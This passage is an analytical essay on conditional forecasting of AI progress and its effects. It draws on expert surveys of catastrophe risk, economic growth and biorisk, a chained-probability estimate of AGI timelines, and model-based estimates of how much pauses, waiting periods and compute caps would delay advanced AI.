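LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For many of its questions, FRI asked panelists to assume one of two levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts from the experts:

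| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The losses are those reported to the FBI, which totaled nearly $21 billion in 2025.

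Panelists also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. When given no scenario to assume, the median expert expected little change. When assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies would also become authoritarian.

FRI says the scenarios allow it to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". In statistics, identifying an effect means separating it from everything else that could produce the same data. FRI doesn't explain in what way the identification is partial, but the forecasts give some clues.

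### What else differs between the two worlds

Lax regulation might both speed up AI progress and make AI companies more likely to cause a disaster. An invented example reproduces the panel's forecasts for 2100. It has 1,000 equally likely futures, with lax regulation in 500 and strict regulation in the other 500.

| Regulation | Rapid futures | Risk if rapid | Slow futures | Risk if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
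| Lax | 150 | 12% | 100 | 5% |
| Strict | 50 | 4% | 300 | 1% |

Progress is moderate in the remaining 400 futures. The average risk is 10% across the 200 rapid futures and 2% across the 400 slow ones, as in the survey. But if something outside politics made progress rapid in all 1,000 futures, the average risk would be 8%, and if it made progress slow in all of them, 3%. In this example, rapid progress itself accounts for 5 of the 8 percentage points between the rapid and slow futures, and lax regulation accounts for the other 3.

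The cybercrime forecasts for 2026 suggest that experts treated the scenarios as evidence about the present, as well as assumptions about future progress. Forecast losses for 2026 are $6 billion higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, even though more than five months of the year had passed when the survey closed and later AI progress could not change the losses in those months. If losses in the slow scenario are spread evenly over the year, losses in the second half would have to be about 50% higher in the rapid scenario to produce that gap. Six months of faster AI progress could hardly explain the whole increase. More likely, experts took rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already helping criminals more than anyone had yet measured.

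Between 2050 and 2100, the median forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe rises by 5 points in the rapid-progress scenario and by 1 point in the slow one. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so slow progress until then could mean a delay of just a few years, in which case the two scenarios should carry similar risks by 2060 or 2070. The median expert seems to have thought either that slow progress until 2030 would leave AI weaker for decades, or that rapid early progress would do lasting harm. But these are medians of separate answers, and the difference between two medians may not match any one expert's view.

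Another comparison is more reassuring, as it suggests that the two imagined worlds don't differ greatly in their dangers other than AI. In the rapid world, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow world, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. AI's 2% therefore implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. If experts had imagined that war or economic collapse held back progress in the slow world, they would probably have put more risk on those causes. This is only rough arithmetic with medians.

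The 2% risk in the slow scenario averages over different reasons for slow progress, such as difficult technology, a loss of investor interest, a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a pause imposed by governments. The fall from 10% to 2% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of deliberately slowing AI down. After a pause, companies might still have the chips and unused ideas to catch up quickly, a shortcut they wouldn't have if the technology had proved difficult, so a forecaster could reasonably put the risk after a temporary pause well above 2%.

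### The economy under rapid progress

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026 and gave respondents three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might still delay its use.

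The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers usually combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The table gives each group's median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 |
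|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 3.5% | 58.3%, 55.0% | 75%, 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0%, 5.3% | 60.0%, 54.0% | 75%, 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 4.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% | 74.5%, 75% |
| Public | 2.8%, 4.5% | 60.0%, 57.7% | 75%, 80% |

All the forecasts are for the United States. Even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth about as fast as in the decades after the Second World War. The economists' most common explanation was that a new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity did. They were much less sure about growth in this scenario, with a median range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s.

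Economists' forecasts for 2025 to 2029 show how the scenarios add up to the headline. Their median forecasts for annual growth were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighted by the average chance they gave each scenario, this comes to:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%

That matches their overall median of 2.5%. Medians don't have to average out this way, so the match suggests, but doesn't prove, that each economist was consistent.

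A reader who disagrees with the weights can replace them. Weights of 10% slow, 40% moderate and 50% rapid, for example, would give growth of 2.9% from the same three conditional forecasts. This is an advantage because panels have been slow to keep up with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the best accuracy on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Surprises like this make overall forecasts outdated, but forecasts that assume a level of progress don't depend on how likely that level seemed at the time. They still rely on the panel's judgement of what capable AI would do, and people who underestimated its progress may have underestimated its effects too.

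Karger and colleagues use the scenarios to estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. Under rapid progress, the share of adults in the labour force falls 7 points by 2050, from 62% to 55%. Under slow progress it falls 2.8 points, mostly because the population is ageing. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million people in today's population, which they round to 10 million. In a footnote they warn that rapid and slow worlds probably differ in other ways, so the difference does not cleanly isolate the effect of AI. FRI expresses the same reservation less explicitly with the word "partially".

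### Where forecasters disagree

Conditional forecasts can also show why experts disagree. Two economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy, and readers can't tell which from the unconditional forecasts alone.

To find out, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts into one wide distribution of possible growth rates for the late 2020s and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts:

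- 78.7% comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16.1% comes from disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
- 4.9% comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- 0.3% comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the spread, and nearly all of that disagreement is about the effects of AI at a given level of ability. The same holds for the economists' forecasts of employment, household income and inequality. These findings contradict the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued that people disagree mainly about the AI itself and hardly at all about its economic effects.

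The result depends on everyone picturing the same scenarios. The rapid scenario includes research, programming and robots, and one economist may have imagined excellent software with clumsy robots while another imagined both working very well. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they pictured different AI, but the difference would count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in similar ways, with software progressing faster than robotics.

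Researchers could apply the same method to a pause to learn whether people who disagree about the date of AGI differ over the chance of a pause or over how much a pause would achieve. The answer would affect what evidence is worth collecting. Better monitoring of politics would help with the first disagreement, and better estimates of how easily companies could evade a pause would help with the second.

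### Policies with their politics removed

The economic study also covered six policies, for which the researchers asked a different kind of question. They told respondents to estimate the effect of each policy in isolation, setting aside the political or other conditions under which a government might adopt it. The answers are therefore interventional forecasts, the kind a legislator needs. The table shows the economists' median estimates for 2030 in percentage points, with the estimate under rapid AI progress after the comma.

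| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1, +0.2 | +0.5, +1 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | +0.3, +0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Guaranteed job for anyone who wants one | 0, 0 | +1, +2 |

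The basic income shows why the instruction matters. Some respondents wrote that rapid AI progress would make such a payment inevitable. Suppose it were introduced only if progress was rapid. Without any of the policies, the economists expected participation in 2030 to be 60% if progress was rapid and 61% across all scenarios. The payment would lower the 60% to 58%. An ordinary pair of conditional forecasts would therefore show a gap of about 3 points, between 58% and 61%, although the payment itself would lower participation by only 2 points.

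By contrast, participants in FRI's 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk seem to have considered everything a pause would reveal about the governments that imposed it. A single sentence of instructions may be enough to change which question people answer, but it is harder to know whether they follow it. For example, someone who has always imagined a basic income being introduced during mass unemployment may struggle to picture it without the unemployment.

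Assuming a scenario can also hide part of a policy's effect. The economists expected the Manhattan Project, under which the government would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on advancing AI, to add 0.3 percentage points to growth in general but only 0.2 points if progress was rapid. One reason may be that the rapid scenario already assumes much of what the project is meant to achieve. One economist argued that the project would raise growth by making rapid progress more likely, a benefit that forecasters must leave out when they assume rapid progress.

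None of the six policies is a pause or a ban. The closest is an electricity tax of $50 per megawatt-hour above a threshold, which would make large training runs more expensive. The median economist expected the tax to have no effect on growth or participation. But the researchers didn't ask whether it would delay AI, so these forecasts don't show whether economists thought the tax was too small to slow companies down or thought slower AI would make little difference to the economy by 2030.

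### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The closest published model for a conditional forecast of AI policy comes from biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The outcome was an epidemic in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, gives the experts' median forecasts:

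| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Language models match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking, adopted by AI companies, and a law requiring companies that make custom genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove about 90% of the risk that the influenza scenario adds.

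The last two rows are a useful model for policy questions because both assume the same AI capabilities and vary only the safeguards. If the researchers had asked for the risk "if governments require screening", forecasters might have reasoned that governments would require it only once AI had become dangerous, and the safeguards could have seemed to raise the risk. Holding capabilities constant rules out that explanation for the difference between the two forecasts.

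The wording doesn't rule out every other reason governments might pass a screening law, such as an attack that nearly succeeded or unusual competence in general. It could also confuse a literal reader, who might wonder what protections on AI models could still prevent if AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. The steep fall to 0.4% suggests that most experts took the scenario to describe what people could do without the safeguards.

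### When the condition has already come true

The 1.5% forecast assumed that models would match the virologists in the first quarter of 2026. The median respondent didn't expect this to happen until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later gave the test to groups of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached the level of a top team by April 2025.

The 0.3% baseline depended on that mistake. By the law of total probability, the baseline must be at least 1.5% multiplied by the chance of the condition. An expert who gave both forecasts can therefore have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because 0.20 × 1.5% is 0.3%. The same expert should apparently have raised the forecast to about 1.5% on learning that models had passed the test.

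A later survey casts doubt on whether forecasters would do so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 superforecasters and experts forecast a similar outcome, an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They answered some time after August 2025, when models had already passed the virology test, and their median was again 0.3%. They were a different group, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Forecasters could also have a good reason to set aside their earlier answers. An expert who had imagined a powerful AI passing the test in the distant future may conclude from its early success that the test was easier than it looked, and that the earlier forecast no longer applies.

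Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed a particular experimental result. The non-profit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. About 5% of those with the models completed the three main tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The forecasters then imagined a repeat with newer models in which 25% succeeded with them and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%.

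The experiment can't cause an epidemic, so its result matters only as evidence of what AI lets people do. In the earlier study, by contrast, forecasters considered the safeguards for what they would prevent. A conditional forecast about a pause mixes the pause's effects with what the pause is evidence of, unless the researchers separate the two.

### From the consequences of AI to its causes

Except in the policy questions, experts in these studies assume a level of AI progress and forecast what follows. To forecast AGI under a pause, a ban or a war, they would instead need to assume the event and forecast AI progress.

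Bayes' rule can turn a conditional forecast round, but the result wouldn't be much use for policy. Take the economists' average 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and suppose they also gave a war over Taiwan by then a 10% chance if progress was rapid and 5% otherwise. Then:

P(rapid | war) = (0.14 × 0.10) / (0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.05) = 0.25

Reversing the forecast would make war seem to raise the chance of rapid AI progress from 14% to 25%, even if every economist believed that war would wreck the supply of chips. This is because the 10% chance of war given rapid progress includes wars that the progress provokes, and these still count when the forecast is reversed. A researcher who wants to know how war affects AI progress has to ask respondents to assume a war and then forecast progress.

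LEAP has come closer to such questions than its reports on catastrophe and cybercrime suggest. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive and which factors would enable or block it by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary gives results for the timing question but not for the one about factors. Assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they agree by 2039 and a 75% chance that they agree by 2065. Multiplied by the 80% chance that they agree at all, these become about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are averages over futures with and without pauses and wars.

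Those results might not provide a conditional forecast anyway. Suppose a panel expects no AGI by 2040 in 60% of futures and blames regulation in a fifth of these, or 12% of all futures. If strict regulation happens in 15% of futures, it blocks AGI in four out of five of them, but if it happens in 60%, it blocks AGI in only one out of five. The panel would list the same obstacles either way, so researchers would also need the probability of each obstacle or, better, a forecast of AGI that assumes the obstacle occurs.

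Another recent LEAP wave covered security and geopolitics, where questions about war, chips and export controls would naturally fit. FRI's summaries of the eighth and ninth waves name this wave but don't describe it. They include no forecasts of AI progress under an invasion of Taiwan, a chip shortage, tighter export controls or a pause.

The existing surveys contain most of what such a question would need. From the biological study, researchers could take the practice of fixing what AI can do before varying the policy. From the economic study, they could take the instruction to ignore why a government adopted it. A panel might then answer four questions about AGI by 2035:

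1. What is the chance overall?
2. What is the chance if, by the end of 2027, AI can complete a month-long software project unaided?
3. What is it in that case if the United States and China also cap training runs from early 2028, whatever their reasons?
4. What is it in that case if neither country restricts training at all?

The difference between the last two answers would be the panel's estimate of what a cap would do if AI was advancing fast. Replacing the cap with a blockade of Taiwan that starts in early 2028 would give the same kind of estimate for the blockade. Paying 60 experts to spend an hour each on these questions would cost $6,000 at the economic study's rate of $100 an hour.

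## Chained probabilities and simulated delays

To estimate how a cap or a war would affect AGI, a researcher can ask a panel for the whole answer, or estimate the parts of the problem separately and calculate the answer from them. One way to do the second is to list everything that must happen before AGI arrives and multiply the probabilities. Another is to build a model of AI progress, run it with and without the shock, and compare the dates when AGI arrives.

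### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the first method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work, set the cost limit at $25 an hour and required companies to have deployed the technology at scale. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, while the contest's judges gave it a chance of between about 10% and 45%.

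| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
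| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability, which for three steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The first five steps are mostly technical and the last five are shocks:

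Technical steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106

Derailment steps: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

All ten: 0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.0040

Together, the five shocks have a 62% chance of stopping a project that has passed every technical step. But removing them would raise the final probability only from 0.4% to 1.1%, because the technical steps alone make it low.

The 16% factor lowers the joint probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. AGI would therefore match the brain's cost-efficiency only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They were 80% sure that the computation AGI needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. A bell curve with that spread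 on a logarithmic scale gives about a 17% chance of at least a thousandfold saving, close to their 16%.

### Shocks in a world on track for AGI

Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. The war step therefore assumes that cheap AGI is in prospect, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think makes war more likely. A country such as Russia might lash out if it saw that an American breakthrough was about to make its exports and military power worthless. They also expect regulation to become more likely as people begin to fear for their jobs. Natural pandemics become less likely in such a world, but engineered ones become more likely.

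The essay's 30% chance that a war derails AGI applies only to futures in which all the technical steps succeed and neither regulation nor AI itself has already stopped progress. By the essay's figures, the technical steps all succeed in about 1% of futures.

Each derailment figure also combines the chance of a shock with the chance that the shock delays AGI beyond 2043. For depressions, the paper gives both. It puts the chance of a depression at about 10% over 20 years and the chance that one would delay AGI past 2043 at 50%, which makes a 5% chance of derailment. A planner could use the 50% as a conditional forecast. The 30% for war could mean a 30% chance of a war that was certain to delay AGI past 2043, or a 60% chance of a war that would do so half the time.

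Changing that step to 100% and leaving the rest alone raises the answer from 0.40% to 0.57%, which probably overstates the effect of regulation. The calculation assumes that the futures in which governments would have stopped AGI are otherwise just like those in which they wouldn't. But a government frightened enough to ban AGI may also be frightened enough to attack a rival that is building it, so without the ban, some of those futures would end in war instead.

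### The multiple-stage objection

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. If all ten steps had the same probability, it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 92% for it to reach 45%. Small changes to the steps also compound. Halving every step's chance of failure, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the product from 0.4% to 12%.

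Critics of such calculations call the usual mistakes the multiple-stage fallacy. One mistake is to adjust too little for the success of earlier steps. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability, and building it takes five steps. Each step has a 90% chance of success if AGI is easy and 30% if it is hard, so any one step on its own has a 60% chance. Multiplying 60% by itself five times gives 8%. But each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the chance rises to 75% for the second step and to 84%, 88% and 89% for the next three. The correct product is 30%. A forecaster who understood this but raised the chance of each of the last four steps only to 65% would get 11%.

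Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust. They assumed, for example, that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world of 2023. Readers can't easily check whether they adjusted enough, because no one can observe the right conditional probability for a step that may never be reached.

Steps can also overlap. Suppose a war over Taiwan has a 30% chance and would prevent chip production from expanding enough for AGI, while without a war the expansion has a 60% chance. The overall chance of expansion is then 42%. Because the expansion can succeed only if there is no war, the later step for avoiding war should be 100%. A forecaster who instead multiplies 42% by a 70% chance of avoiding war counts the risk of war twice and gets 29%. In the essay, the chip step does come before the war step. According to a footnote, another order might make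 more sense in places, but the order matters more for the estimates for 2100 than for those for 2043.

The last complaint is that a chain leaves out alternative routes. Very efficient software could make up for expensive chips, and an AI that was good only at research might go on to design the robots. One critic compared the method to asking whether five random quantities are all above average when only their total has to be. There is about a 3% chance that all five are above average, but a 50% chance that their total is.

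This criticism is partly unfair to the essay. Its cost step combines software and hardware, so great strength in one can offset weakness in the other. The essay also keeps the steps general, and its only firm assumption about the route is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. But it still multiplies by separate probabilities for algorithms and fast learning, and an unexpectedly good result on one doesn't raise the others.

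### The chain after three years

The technical estimates are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

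Someone who shares this view would put the essay's first two steps close to 100%. That alone raises the answer only to 1.7%, but the later steps would also need new figures, because AGI software in 2028 would leave 15 years, and a large supply of AI researchers, for cutting costs, designing robots and building factories. One of the essay's authors had told a critic that the fast-learning step depended heavily on when the algorithms were invented, since 2038 would leave little time for training.

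With 90% for each of the five technical steps and the old figures for the shocks, the chain gives 22%. Without the shocks it would give 59%, so they lower the forecast by 37 percentage points, compared with less than one in the 2023 version. As forecasters become more confident about the technology, their forecasts depend more on regulation and war, for which the essay's estimates are rough guesses.

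### From six weeks to two or three days

A shock changes the chained probability only if it pushes AGI past 2043, so a pause that moved AGI from 2030 to 2040 would not change it. A simulation can instead estimate the length of the delay.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

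The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities had a median of only 2–3 days in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

In the model, AI gets better at research as it improves, including at judging which experiments are worth running, and this speeds up further progress. To estimate the effect of a policy, the modellers change one input and see how far the arrival dates move. They are unsure of many other inputs, so they report the median of a wide range of results.

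Six weeks can shrink to a few days because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have. Some arithmetic much cruder than the project's model shows how. Suppose AI research with the present model runs at 1.7 times its historical pace, and with the new model it would run at 1.8 times. If the new model arrives 42 days late, the researchers spend those days working at the slower pace:

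Delay = 42 × (1 − 1.7 / 1.8) = 2.3 days

In this arithmetic, a delay of 2–3 days corresponds to a new model that would speed up research by 5–8%. With a 50% speedup, the delay would be 14 days. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for the six weeks, the delay would have been the full 42 days.

The calculation also depends on the dangerous capabilities first appearing in a model after the delayed one. If the delayed model would have been the first to have them, they could arrive almost six weeks late. Even then, the researchers would start the run in January with whatever they had learned since November, and might train a better model as a result.

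### Waiting periods and compute caps

Other policies have much larger effects in similar models. Häggström (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a wait of 60–90 days for AI companies in general. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer a cap on the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. The table gives their estimate for the cap and Lifland's for the other policies.

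| Policy | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

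A 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Häggström, who considers the promise hopelessly inadequate, assumes that Anthropic will release six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. If research stopped for 14 days each time, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. As with the training delay, they attribute the smaller effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

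The cap has a much larger effect than postponing a pretraining run because it reduces the compute available for capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this research, so a 15% cap would cut that amount by more than three-quarters. If a pretraining run is postponed, the company can use the chips for other experiments. In the crude arithmetic above, the extra chips would cancel out the delay if they made the remaining research 6% faster.

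elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, expect a compute cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to matter more later. Ideally, they would combine the two policies.

According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model also assumes that compute grows on a fixed schedule, by about 180% a year, however fast AI progresses. At that rate, a company that waits six weeks has about 13% more compute when it starts. ronbodkin considers a fixed schedule reasonable for about two years if markets don't crash, so it should be good enough for a six-week delay. It would not work for a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips directly, or for a pause long enough to scare away the investors who pay for them. A modeller could use a different schedule for each of these cases, but it would most likely have to come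 from expert judgement.

### What rivals do

A delay at one company postpones the world's first dangerous AI only if that company would otherwise have built it first. If Anthropic has a one-month lead and loses two months, the first dangerous AI arrives at most one month later. If Anthropic is behind, the delay makes no difference to the date. Almost any lead would be longer than a delay of 2–3 days, but for a longer pause the size of the lead would matter a great deal.

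Rivals may also speed up because they see a chance to overtake the leader, or slow down because the leader has made it safer to do so. Amodei hopes they will slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff who care about them. OpenAI had already announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that new safeguards were guiding its pace. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If so, OpenAI was slowing down for its own reasons, and a modeller shouldn't attribute that delay to Anthropic.

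China's response is harder to predict. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. On that view, the United States could lose some months and still pull ahead later. A forecasting model that treats the American lead as a fixed number of months, which each week of delay uses up, would exaggerate how much a pause would set the United States back.

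### A simulated delay beside a judged pair

Suppose a site had asked when dangerous AI would arrive if Anthropic delayed its training run and if it didn't. The difference between the two forecasts could easily have had the wrong sign, as in the earlier example of a government pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave the recent speed of AI progress as one of two reasons for slowing down. A forecaster might therefore take news of a delay as evidence of fast progress and move the expected date two months earlier, even if they agreed with Lifland that the delay itself postponed dangerous AI by 2–3 days.

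The simulation avoids this problem because it gives an interventional answer, but the modellers still have to decide what would have happened without the delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the run would not have started in November, and the announcement had even less effect than it does in the model.

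A judged pair can also include things that the modellers left out. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The first commenter pointed out that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Forecasters would allow for both when judging the delay's effects. The simulated 2–3 days covers only a six-week late start, so it is useful for deciding about the late start alone but is little help in judging the whole package.

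How far to trust a simulation depends on its structure, since one debatable assumption can move the forecast by more than a year. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI improves only a sixth as fast at recognising research that will prove useful in the real world, arguing that this judgement is hard to measure and so hard to train. In the variant, AI that can beat top experts at virtually every task arrives in February 2029, 20 months later than the June 2027 date given by the faster rate from the AI Futures Project's model.

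An error in the date wouldn't necessarily spoil the estimate of a delay, because the modellers subtract one run from another and much of the error may cancel out. An error in how much AI speeds up research is more serious, since the effect of getting a new model late depends on that speed-up. The project's forecasts had badly underestimated it. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) warns against completely trusting its own model or any other.

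Simulation and judgement can also share the work. Suppose the leading company stopped all research for six months while its nearest rival was three months behind. A simple model can calculate the delay to the first AGI for each way the rival might respond:

- The rival carries on as before, and AGI comes three months late.
- The rival also stops for six months, and AGI comes six months late.
- The rival works harder and gains a month, and AGI comes two months late.

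A panel told to ignore why the leader stopped can then estimate how likely each response is. If its estimates are 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected delay is 0.50 × 3 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.7 months.

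## How accurate and consistent conditional forecasts are

Researchers can check conditional forecasts for consistency as soon as a forecaster gives them. To check accuracy, they have to wait until they know whether the condition was met and then what the outcome was. Even then, they can score only one forecast in each pair, because the other is annulled when its condition isn't met.

### A rule that superforecasters broke

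The probability of an outcome U can't be lower than the probability that a condition c comes about and U happens too:

P(U) ≥ P(U | c) × P(c)

Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, gives a warning sign a 20% chance, and would raise the chance of extinction to 30% if the sign appeared. The chance of both the sign and extinction is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, which is more than the forecaster's 5% overall chance of extinction. For these forecasts to be consistent, the chance of extinction without the sign would have to be (0.05 − 0.06) / 0.80 = −1.25%, which is impossible.

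Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters in their conditional tree study often made it at first. The survey automatically checked answers and prompted anyone who had broken the rule to revise, but only once per question, so the researchers later contacted people whose answers were still inconsistent. The study's scores therefore come from corrected answers, and people working without such a check would probably do worse. The researchers themselves often found the questions hard to think about.

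The rule mostly catches mistakes about improbable outcomes. In the opening example, AGI by 2035 has a 48% chance and war a 10% chance, so any wartime forecast would pass. Asking for forecasts both with and without the condition gives a stricter test, because their weighted average has to match the headline. But rounding makes this test unreliable when the condition is unlikely. If a pause has a 5% chance and the headline is 48%, a forecast of 49% without a pause implies 29% with one, while 50% implies 10%. Few people can tell a 49% chance from 50%, so a mismatch of this size is weak evidence of a mistake.

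McCaslin and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little experimental evidence on how best to ask people for conditional forecasts. Their survey shuffled the questions within each period, which keeps the order from favoring any one question but doesn't measure how much order matters. Researchers have since tested how wording affects the answers of language models, which can be given the same question repeatedly without earlier answers affecting later ones.

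### How many pairs a test needs

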